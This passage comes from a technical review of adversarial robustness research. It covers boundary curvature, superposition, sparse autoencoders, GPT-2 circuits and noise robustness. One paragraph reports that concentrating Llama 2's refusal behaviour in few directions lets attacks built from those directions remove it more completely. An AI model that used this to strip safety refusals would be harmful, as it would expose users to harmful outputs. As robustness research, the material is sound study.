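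Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked at the boundary itself, in slices that contained the direction towards it and one random direction. After adversarial training, the boundary appeared flatter and further from the image. This evidence is more direct, but it comes from only a few slices, and a boundary's apparent shape depends on the slice.

### Penalising curvature directly

Low curvature might be a side effect of adversarial training and not the reason it works. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without training them on attacked images. Their method, CURE, moves each image a short way in the direction that a single-step ℓ∞ attack would take and measures how much the gradient changes. It adds the squared length of this change to the ordinary loss. They applied CURE to standard networks for 20 passes through the data and then attacked them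 with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet | Standard | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide ResNet | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE gave 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gave. On SVHN, at 12/255, the comparison was 28.4% against 33%.

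A penalty on changes in the gradient could easily cause gradient masking, so the researchers tried other attacks on the Wide ResNet. PGD with 100 steps lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients left it at 44.5%. These tests predate AutoAttack, which might have lowered accuracy further.

Because CURE changes the training objective, it is better evidence of cause than a comparison of finished networks. Making the loss less curved near the training images was enough to produce substantial robustness, but this result doesn't show how many bends the boundary has further away.

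Curvature can also refer to a network's internal responses. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures how sharply these responses change direction as an input gradually changes, as in a video. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the responses followed a straighter path than the images themselves. This was not true of networks trained to withstand image corruptions. But straighter paths don't mean a simpler representation overall. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that 95% of the variation in the 512 signals just before a ResNet-18's output lay along 12 directions after standard training and 143 after adversarial training.

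### Looking for forced bends

Kienitz and his co-authors looked for places where a robust boundary has to bend. Their method uses only the training images:

1. Take an image x′ and find its 3,072 nearest neighbours in another class. With one more point than there are dimensions, a single flat surface can normally separate x′ from all of them.
2. Form the convex hull of the neighbours, which is the set of all their weighted averages.
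3. Find the point of the hull nearest to x′. Call this point x̄′ and its distance from x′ r′.
4. Compare r′ with half the distance from x′ to its nearest neighbour in the other class.
5. Repeat for every image and every other class. The smallest r′ in the dataset is R\*.

If all the neighbours lie on one side of a flat surface, so does every average of them. An attacker with a budget of r′ can move x′ to one of those averages, x̄′. A classifier therefore needs a curved boundary to label x̄′ and every neighbour correctly.

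For example, if a red point is at (0, 0.4) and two blue points are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the nearest average of the blue points is (0, 0), so r′ is 0.4. Half the distance to the nearest blue point is 0.54. With a budget of 0.5, the regions that an attacker can reach from the red and blue points don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists. But the red region extends down between the blue ones, so no straight line can separate them.

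Kienitz and his co-authors call x̄′ a critical point when r′ is less than half the nearest distance between classes. They use two versions of this test, one with the nearest distance for the image in question and a stricter one with the smallest distance in the whole dataset. The results for the stricter test were:

| Dataset | Half the smallest distance between classes | R\* | Critical points |
|---|---|---|---|
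| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 | 2,501 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 | 132 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.799 | 0.906 | 0 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is below R\*, so the method doesn't establish that any extra bend is necessary at that budget. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes longer than R\*, because changing 340 colour values by 8/255 each is enough to exceed it.

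### Do robust networks have more bends?

To see whether trained networks have these bends, Kienitz and his co-authors gave the 132 CIFAR-10 critical points to thirteen published robust networks. For comparison, they retrained the same designs without adversarial training. They tabulate four pairs, named here after the lead researchers behind the robust versions, Andriushchenko, Ding, Rebuffi and Rice:

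| Network | Same label at x′ and x̄′, standard | Same label, robust | Average confidence in that label, standard | Average confidence, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko | 62% | 79% | 0.887 | 0.535 |
| Ding | 52% | 93% | 0.913 | 0.979 |
| Rebuffi | 50% | 94% | 0.844 | 0.643 |
| Rice | 54% | 92% | 0.863 | 0.635 |

They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries. But keeping the label at x̄′ proves a bend only if the network also labels the neighbours correctly. In the example with three points, the flat line y = −0.3 keeps the red label at (0, 0) and gives the red point a wide margin of 0.7, but it misclassifies both blue points. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks do misclassify some unusual training images. Such errors could widen the margin and produce the same percentages without any extra bends.

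The sample is also small. The 132 critical points come from 0.03% of the 450,000 possible combinations of an image and another class (50,000 images with nine other classes each). The robust and standard networks in each pair differ by 22 to 58 of these points. Standard networks also keep the label at half or more of the points, so the result is weak evidence about the total number of bends. The networks in each pair also differ in more than robustness, because the researchers retrained the standard versions with one optimiser on the original images alone, while the robust versions had been trained with various methods.

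Most of the critical points are blurred versions of the original image with no recognisable object. Kienitz and his co-authors argue that training a network to give such images a definite label amounts to adding wrong labels. To test this, they added the 26,608 critical points that CIFAR-10 has under the looser test to the training set with their original labels, and accuracy on ordinary test images fell. Even if robust networks have extra bends at these points, the bends don't reflect a finer distinction between classes such as cats and dogs.

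### Spikes in a flatter surface

A boundary can be nearly flat overall and still have thin spikes. Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021), in *Heating Up Decision Boundaries*, looked for spikes by simulating particles that start at a test image and move in tiny random steps. They recorded how often a particle entered a region with the wrong label within a fixed time, then divided this probability, slightly adjusted for the number of dimensions, by the share of the ball around the image that the wrong region fills.

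For a flat boundary in thousands of dimensions, the ratio is about 2, because a particle that reaches the boundary is equally likely to end up on either side. The ratio is much higher for a thin spike, because a particle can run into the spike even though it fills almost no volume.

Georgiev and colleagues tested 1,000 images for each kind of training. Around each image, they chose a ball in which the network misclassified 1% of the volume. These balls were larger on average after adversarial training, so the errors were further from the images. The boundaries were also flatter, as measured by comparing the typical distance to the boundary with the greatest distance possible for a misclassified region of that volume. Only a flat boundary reaches that maximum.

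However, the particle measure did not settle at the value for a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, the typical result matched that of a surface whose radius of curvature is about twelve times the ball's radius. At the edge of the ball, such a surface departs from a plane by only about 4% of the ball's radius.

The spiky cases, with a ratio above 10, made up as much as 1.3% of the images after ordinary training, 2.1% after adversarial training and 2.6% after training with random noise. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that defence training creates spikes by imposing extra conditions on the boundary that sometimes conflict. But among 1,000 images, ordinary and adversarial training differ by about eight images, which could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that adversarial training leaves some fine structure in place than that it adds more.

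### Boundaries that vary between training runs

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, measured how much a boundary changes when training is repeated from a different random start, using the probability that two such networks label the same image differently. They trained three network designs ten times each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared their labels on 100,000 artificial images made to resemble each dataset. Adversarial training at 10/255 made the networks disagree more.

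However, the amount of disagreement between two networks doesn't measure how complex their boundaries are. Networks with straight boundaries at different angles disagree about every point between the two lines, and networks with identical chessboard-patterned boundaries never disagree. Disagreement is also closely tied to accuracy. Two networks that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of images, but two that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy in these experiments, which may explain much of the extra disagreement.

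Lei and colleagues do argue that adversarial training makes boundaries more complex, but for a different reason. They propose calling a boundary simple if a network trained on a small part of the data would learn nearly the same one. Under adversarial training, each example represents a ball of inputs around it, so they expect more examples to affect the boundary's position. This is plausible, but their experiments with partial training sets do not compare standard with adversarial training.

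### Where the linear pieces go

A network's linear pieces meet at borders where a unit switches on or off. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked how many of these borders pass close to the data during training. They typically chose 25 perpendicular directions around an image and took a short step both ways along each, giving 50 points. They then counted the units in each layer that were on at some of these points and off at others, because the border of such a unit passes near the image.

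The count usually fell at first, rose while the network learned to fit the training images, and later fell again. The networks became more robust during this second fall, even though their training was standard. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist PGD after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps, its accuracy under attack was almost equal to its clean accuracy.

In exact two-dimensional slices through a small MNIST network, the borders between linear pieces had moved away from the training images and crowded along the decision boundary rather than disappearing. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) had already found, in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, that borders tend to move away from training points. Earlier results cited in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (2020) suggest that under simple assumptions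 the total number of pieces hardly changes during training, so fewer pieces near the data need not mean fewer overall.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, offer a partial explanation. They prove a bound showing that if the density of borders near the data is low, the network's output can't be very steep there on average, unless the later layers greatly amplify small changes. In a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, density and steepness fell together as robustness rose. They caution that the bound may not fully explain the connection, because the amplification by later layers also changes during training.

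The reported robustness also calls for caution, because an output that is almost constant around an image can cause gradient masking. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench loses twenty percentage points of accuracy under attack, so it would be surprising if ordinary training nearly closed the gap between accuracy with and without attack. The effect also depends on the network's design. It disappeared, or came much later, when Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals in each layer.

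*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) provides a more direct test, because its training method enlarges the linear pieces around the data and moves the decision boundary farther from the data. On four datasets, this improved both accuracy under attack and provably robust accuracy. Since the method changes both the pieces and the margin, the effect of larger pieces alone remains unknown.

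### Flat nearby, bent overall

Hard training examples can make a network's decision boundary bend sharply near the data. Ramesh and colleagues showed this with 1,200 points from two classes in a plane, measuring each point's difficulty by the average length of its loss gradient during training. A network trained on all the points learned a boundary that curved around the difficult ones, while a network trained on the easiest 720 learned a smoother one. Humayun and colleagues found a related effect in MNIST, where borders took longer to move away from the data when randomly labelled images were added.

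Leaving out difficult images also made networks that classify photographs somewhat more robust. Under a very weak attack, with a tenth of the usual budget, a ResNet-18 had 49.51% accuracy after standard training on a random 60% of CIFAR-10 and 56.11% after standard training on the easiest 60%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.30% to 89.57%. With adversarial training and the usual budget, robust accuracy rose less, from 46.27% to 48.01%.

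An example with five points shows how a boundary can be smoother near the data and still have more bends overall. The red points are at (0, 0.1), (2, −0.1) and (4, 0.1), and the blue points are at (1, −0.1) and (3, −0.1). The horizontal axis separates the two colors except for the middle red point, which is below it with the blue points. A standard classifier could follow the axis and dip around that point in a small V, with corners at (1.9, 0), (2, −0.2) and (2.1, 0). This classifies all five points correctly, but the boundary passes within 0.045 of the middle point.

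A robust classifier could use a square wave instead. Its boundary runs below the first red point at a height of −1, rises to 1 halfway to the first blue point, passes over that point and drops back to −1 before the middle red point. It continues in the same way to the end of the row. Every point is now at least half a unit from the boundary, and the corners are further away still:

| Measurement | Standard boundary | Robust boundary |
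|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Corners within 0.2 of a point | 3 | 0 |
| Distance from the nearest corner to a point | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| Corners in total | 3 | 8 |

Measurements of loss curvature or linear pieces near the data capture only local complexity. They support the claim that robust networks respond more smoothly around real images, and CURE shows that this smoothness can itself produce robustness.

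Showing that robust boundaries have more bends overall would require counting all the bends, and none of these studies does that. Kienitz and his co-authors come closest with their critical points, but they test only a few places. Disagreement between training runs supports neither claim, since it can rise or fall without any change in the number of bends.

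## Does robust training leave fewer and cleaner features inside the network?

According to one theory, standard networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and attacks exploit the overlap. If so, adversarial training should leave fewer features, with less overlap between them. Experiments on toy networks support this theory, but results on real networks are mixed.

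### How overlap helps an attacker

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, one per unit. Many researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. The layer's activity is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A layer with two units has at most two perpendicular directions, so if it stores three features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

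Suppose a layer with two units stores the evidence for three classes along the directions (1, 0) for cat, (0.6, 0.8) for dog and (0, 1) for truck. The network scores each class by multiplying the class's direction by the layer's activity, number by number, and adding the results. A picture with cat evidence of 1 and no dog or truck evidence produces the activity (1, 0), which gives a cat score of 1 but also a dog score of 0.6. This false dog signal is called interference. It does no harm here because cat still has the highest score.

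An attacker who wants the answer "dog" does best by adding evidence for a truck. Adding 0.1 of truck evidence raises the dog score by 0.08 and leaves the cat score unchanged. Adding 0.1 of dog evidence raises the dog score by 0.1 but also the cat score by 0.06, so the gap narrows by only 0.04. Removing 0.1 of cat evidence also narrows it by 0.04. The most efficient ℓ2 attack therefore changes the truck evidence twice as much as the other two:

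| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.47 |

This change has a length of 0.41, and a slightly larger one makes the network answer "dog", although the picture still contains five times as much evidence for a cat as for a dog. If the network had three units and perpendicular directions, each score would equal the evidence for its class. The attacker would then need a change of at least 0.71, which would make the evidence for the two classes equal.

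Superposition is useful to a network because most images contain only a few of the features it can detect. Packing 401 features as evenly as possible into 80 dimensions gives a typical overlap of about 0.1 between any two. If ten other features are present at a strength of 0.5, their interference with a given feature mostly cancels, leaving about 0.16. But an attacker who shifts all 400 other features by just 0.05, each in the harmful direction, changes the given feature's measured strength by 2. Small shifts add up similarly across the many weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, but here the vulnerability comes from how the network stores its features, which may themselves be reliable.

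### Small networks with a known amount of overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first tested this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks that compress artificial features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. As the networks began to represent more features than the layer had dimensions, which is called superposition, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attack. In a brief trial, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks with a norm 80% as large as the input's.

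Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack for a linear layer of this kind. To move the answer from class s to class t, the attacker should change each input feature i in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

where vᵢ is the feature's direction and wₛ and wₜ are the directions of the two classes. In the example above, the difference between dog and cat is (−0.4, 0.8), which gives −0.4 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.8 for truck.

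They then trained networks to identify the class with the most evidence, after passing the evidence through a layer with fewer units than classes. PGD's attacks closely matched the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two units and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. When the layer had as many units as classes, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one.

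The formula may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks arrange their features at the same angles to one another, the best attack on one network is also the best attack on the other, even if one arrangement is rotated. Features that often occur together in the data restrict the possible arrangements. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on independent features, compared with 98% when strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

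This is good evidence that overlap can make a network vulnerable, but the strongest comparison changes more than overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding units also gives the network more capacity, so this is not the same as removing overlap in a network of fixed size.

Overlap between features also explains less when a network has more dimensions to represent them. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two units, the overlap between class directions closely predicted how an attack changed the scores of the other eight classes (a correlation of 0.89). For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. With ten units, attacks still succeeded, but the correlation was only 0.16. Stevinson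 and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Does adversarial training reduce the overlap?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis suggest that overlap between features, called superposition, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 units, and varied how often each feature appeared. They measured superposition as features per dimension (the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of units), and found more of it when features were rarer. Their attacks changed inputs by 10% of the average input length.

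Networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis compared a standard and a robust network in detail and found that the average interference was about twice as high in the standard one.

The number of features per dimension only partly explained how vulnerable a network was to attack. Robust networks were often harder to attack than this number predicted, and vulnerability dropped when features lay in opposite pairs. Features in opposite directions interfere less harmfully because each pushes the other's reading below zero, and the network's output units set negative values to zero.

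The measure can also fall even if the network still represents every feature. Adversarial training penalises large weights, and shrinking every weight by 10% lowers the sum of squares by 19%. Showing that robust networks store fewer features requires counting the features.

### Which features disappear?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) made this count in the same kind of network. It counted a feature as dropped if the vector of weights leading from it had a length below 0.01. Robust networks dropped more features than standard ones at each of four levels of rarity, and the dropped features tended to interfere more with the others. Elimadi chose these levels because the difference was consistent there. Both kinds of network dropped most features when features were much more common, and kept them all when features were extremely rare.

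He then made 30 of the 100 features strong, multiplying their values by 6.0, and the other 70 weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2, to imitate the distinction that Ilyas and colleagues draw between robust and non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels, while the standard network dropped none at the two levels where features were rarest.

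The sizes of the features and the attack explain this result. At the rarest level, each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, and a strong feature has a value of about 5.7 while a weak one has a value of about 0.19. An average input has a length of a little over 9, so the attack has a length of about 0.9, which is nearly five times the value of a weak feature but only a sixth of the value of a strong one. The attack can therefore hide a weak feature or make an absent one appear present. Leaving out a weak feature also adds only 1/900 as much squared error as leaving out a strong one.

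The experiment shows that adversarial training drops small features, but not that it drops spurious ones, because the network only had to reproduce its input and there were no classes for a feature to belong to. Elimadi acknowledges that these features only approximate robust and non-robust features in real classification.

### Counting features in image classifiers

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs a layer's activity as a combination of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on four ImageNet ResNet-18s, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They limited the SAEs to 8, 16 or 32 active directions at a time. At the same limit, the SAEs reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately.

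Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with more features should be harder to describe with a few entries. They could not think of another change in the network that would lower the error. But it could also fall if most of the variation in a layer lay along a few directions, because a few entries could then describe the layer well even if the remaining features overlapped heavily. The lower error shows that the layer's activity is easier to summarise, but it is weaker evidence of less superposition than a count of features would be.

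Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last of the four stages, an average of 126 entries were active on clean images and 351 on images attacked with PGD. An attack that nudges many overlapping features at once would have this effect, but an SAE might also activate more entries for any activity that differs from its training data.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result by estimating the number of features from the SAE's activity. If pᵢ is the share of total activity that belongs to dictionary entry i, the effective number of features is

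F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four entries have equal shares of the activity, F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of units, and a value above 1 means features must overlap.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise or lower the number of effective features. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the number as much as doubled when networks had to separate only two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Among single-hidden-layer networks trained on MNIST, those with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the late layers disappeared in a version of the network a quarter as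 wide.

They describe two regimes, one in which a network with spare capacity adds features that help it withstand attacks, and another in which a network with little capacity for its task has to give up some features. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18s had to separate a thousand ImageNet classes instead of ten. But the two studies also measured different things, and neither counted features directly.

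F can rise without a network learning new features. If the activity in the four-entry example becomes evenly spread, F rises from 2.6 to 4 with the same four entries. F can also rise without more overlap, since a layer with 512 units could double its features from 100 to 200 and still keep them perpendicular. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against the claim that overlap makes networks vulnerable than against the claim that robust networks always have fewer features. Bereska and colleagues also cannot explain why, in some networks, mild adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it below the starting point.

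### From features to circuits in GPT-2

Even if a robust network has fewer features, the computation connecting them could be complicated. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared features and computation in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters.

Words cannot change by small amounts, so the attack altered the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model converts pieces of text into. Elimadi continued training the published model on a billion pieces of web text, once in the standard way and six times adversarially with different settings. Every version used the same text in the same order. In the main robust model, the attack could change each embedding by up to 10% of the average embedding length, and attacked text made up half of the training loss.

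The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Before comparing the models' internals, Elimadi checked that they performed the task about equally well. The standard model was right 99.6% of the time and the robust one 99.4%. He also checked for gradient masking by testing whether a ten-step attack raised the loss by almost the same amount as a single-step one. Four of the six robust models passed. The ten-step attack raised the loss by 0.362 in the main robust model, compared with 1.642 in the standard model.

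Elimadi trained matching SAEs on one layer of each model, with 12,288 dictionary entries and an average of 32 active at a time. The SAE's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. On the names task, 1,612 entries were active at the relevant words in the standard model and 1,196 in the robust one, a reduction of 26%. The robust model had fewer active entries with all three SAEs that he trained on each model. On another task, choosing a year later than a given one, the reduction was 36%. But the robust model was also worse at this task, so it may have used fewer features because it had partly lost the ability.

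To measure the computation, Elimadi looked for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task almost by itself. He divided GPT-2 into 156 components with 32,491 connections between them and ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the answer. He kept the top k connections at their normal values and set the rest to the values they have when the two names in the sentence are swapped.

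Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour this circuit reproduces:

F(k) = (Y of the circuit − Y with everything swapped) / (Y of the full model − Y with everything swapped)

Y is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. For example, if Y is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything swapped and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. Elimadi tested 16 values of k, mostly doubling each time, and recorded the first that reached each level:

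| Faithfulness | Connections, standard model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 95% faithfulness, the standard model's circuit includes about half of the connections and the robust model's only 6%. At 70%, the robust model's circuit is the larger one, but Elimadi does not regard anything below 85% as a true circuit because it leaves out too much of the behaviour. A few strong connections may produce most of the standard model's behaviour, with thousands of weak ones producing the rest and mattering only when a researcher wants a nearly complete explanation.

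All four robust models that passed the checks needed fewer connections than the standard model at 90% and 95%. So did the robust model in a new pair trained on different web text, which needed 2,000 connections for 95% while the standard model needed 8,000. The result at 70% was less consistent. In the new pair, the standard model needed more connections at that level too (1,000 against 512).

The eightfold difference at 95% depends partly on taking the first value of k that reaches the target. The main robust model reached 97% with 2,000 connections but fell to 92% with 4,000, because some of the added connections work against the right answer. If the circuit has to stay above 95% as it grows, the robust model needs 8,000 connections and the standard one needs 16,000. The fourfold difference at 90% remains under this stricter rule. These are the smallest circuits that one search method found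 on a coarse grid, so smaller ones may exist.

Elimadi also measured, without using an SAE, how quickly the variation in a layer's activity falls off from its largest direction to its smallest. The decline was steeper in more robust models, which supports the SAE results and confirms that these models' activity is simpler in one sense. But it also fits the explanation that SAEs do better on these models because the variation is concentrated in fewer directions. Ramesh and colleagues found the opposite in a ResNet-18, so image networks do not necessarily show the same concentration.

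### Other evidence from language models

The number of active features also depends on the SAE. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes retraining a GPT-2 SAE to stay accurate under worst-case small changes to its input. With one retraining method, the SAE activated only a fifth as many features on ordinary text, though its reconstructions were slightly worse. This difference is much larger than the 26% difference between Elimadi's models, so comparisons between models are meaningful only when their SAEs have the same design and training, as his did.

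SAEs can also make attacks on language models less effective. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserted SAEs into models including Llama 3.1 8B, so that one layer's activity had to pass through the SAE's dictionary. Attacks designed for the original model succeeded less often when the SAE allowed fewer active entries. This fits the idea that attacks need many features at once, but there are other possible explanations. An SAE that allows few active entries discards information of every kind, and an attack made for one model may fail on any altered version of it.

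A cleaner representation can even be easier to attack. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how Llama 2 7B represents its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Training with disturbances to the model's internal activity concentrated this tendency in fewer directions than other safety training did. The resulting model was more resistant to attacks built from other models' refusal directions but more vulnerable to attacks built from its own. When a behaviour depends on only a few directions, an attacker who finds them can remove it more completely.

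### Are the remaining features more genuine?

Suppose a cow classifier has 20 genuine features and 10 spurious ones, and adversarial training drops all the faint ones. If 15 genuine features, all fine textures, and 2 spurious ones are faint, 5 genuine and 8 spurious features remain. The share of genuine features falls from 67% to 38%, even though the network has fewer than half as many features. If 2 genuine and 8 spurious features are faint instead, the share rises to 90%. The number of features falls in both cases, so a lower count doesn't show whether the share of genuine features has risen or fallen.

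To test whether an image network relies on the object or its surroundings, researchers could sort its SAE entries by which of the two they respond to, then remove each group and see how much accuracy falls. None of these studies ran this test. A comparable test in GPT-2 would add a misleading cue to the sentences and check which model follows it. Good performance on the original sentences does not show whether a model would follow such a cue.

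Existing evidence gives little reason to think that fewer features means more genuine ones. Chen and colleagues found fewer object detectors in robust image networks. Gorton and Lewis studied robust networks from the same published collection in which Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ2 training usually increased reliance on backgrounds. Adversarial training can therefore make a network's activity easier to describe while making its answers depend more on image backgrounds.

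## Does robustness to random noise have the same effects as robustness to attack?

Random noise does much less harm than an attack of the same size, so a model can withstand noise with smaller changes than it needs to withstand attacks. Of the three claims about adversarial robustness, the one about simpler boundaries applies best to noise robustness. Training with noise can also make a network respond to features that people recognise. But there is no good evidence that it reduces reliance on spurious cues, and analysis of a simple linear model suggests that it may increase that reliance.

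### Why random noise moves the score so little

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x + b. An ℓ2 attack of length r points along the weight vector w and changes the score by r times the length of w. Noise of the same length points in a random direction, so its effect is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that direction and w. In d dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. For a random direction, they all have the same average, which must be 1/d, so the typical cosine is 1/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so random noise typically moves the score only about 1/55 as far as an attack of the same length.

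The linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, described earlier, had a score of 20 and an ℓ2 margin of 0.36. Random noise must have a length of about 20 for its typical effect on the score to be as large as the score itself, and even then it changes the label only 16% of the time. Noise of that length changes each colour value by about 92 of 255 levels, which is clearly visible.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to curved boundaries whose curvature is small enough. The condition is strict because a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, so noise travels a long way before crossing it. Over a distance L, a surface with radius of curvature R deviates from a flat one by about L²/2R. With L = 20, the deviation is about 200/R, which is small compared with the margin of 0.36 only if R is well above 560.

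They also studied an attacker who can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the margin. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only ten, so even an attacker this restricted can be dangerous. In one demonstration, the attacker could only combine faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the resulting invisible pattern made a network label a picture "pineapple".

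On four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the average length of the shortest successful change was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The smallest m in these measurements was d/100, and Fawzi and colleagues show only an example for purely random noise. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) later derived similar results for other kinds of random noise. The close fit between the measured and predicted lengths suggests that even standard networks have fairly flat boundaries in most directions, which agrees with the finding that boundaries near an image curve strongly in only a few directions.

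### Errors in noise and nearby attacks

Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each colour value. If a flat boundary lies at distance D from an image, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this in reverse, to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise:

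D = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.00003% | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54. A network that fails on 1% of such noisy images should have an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the original image than the noisy images are. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the boundary only a third further away. For the boundary to be 0.5 away, the usual ℓ2 budget, the network can fail on only about three noisy images in ten million.

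Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network's error rate was 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction, whether the network had standard, noise or adversarial training. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. Noise training and adversarial training both reduced errors in noise and increased the distance to the boundary, but noise training had more effect on the errors and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

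The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for boundaries of any shape. Among all error regions that contain a given share μ of the noisy images, a region with a flat border leaves the median noisy image furthest from an error. That distance is again −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), so no network with the same error rate on noisy images can have a larger median distance. The inequality applies only to attacks that start from noisy images. For clean images, the evidence linking noise errors to adversarial examples comes from the measurements.

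Adversarial training can also make a network less robust to random noise. An MNIST network that Madry and colleagues adversarially trained resists small ℓ∞ attacks, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. When random pixels were turned black or white, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the standard network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to round pixel values, which removes small changes but not occasional large ones.

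### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses a classifier's answers on noisy images to build a new classifier with a provable margin. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the new classifier's answer as the label that the original classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below

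R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

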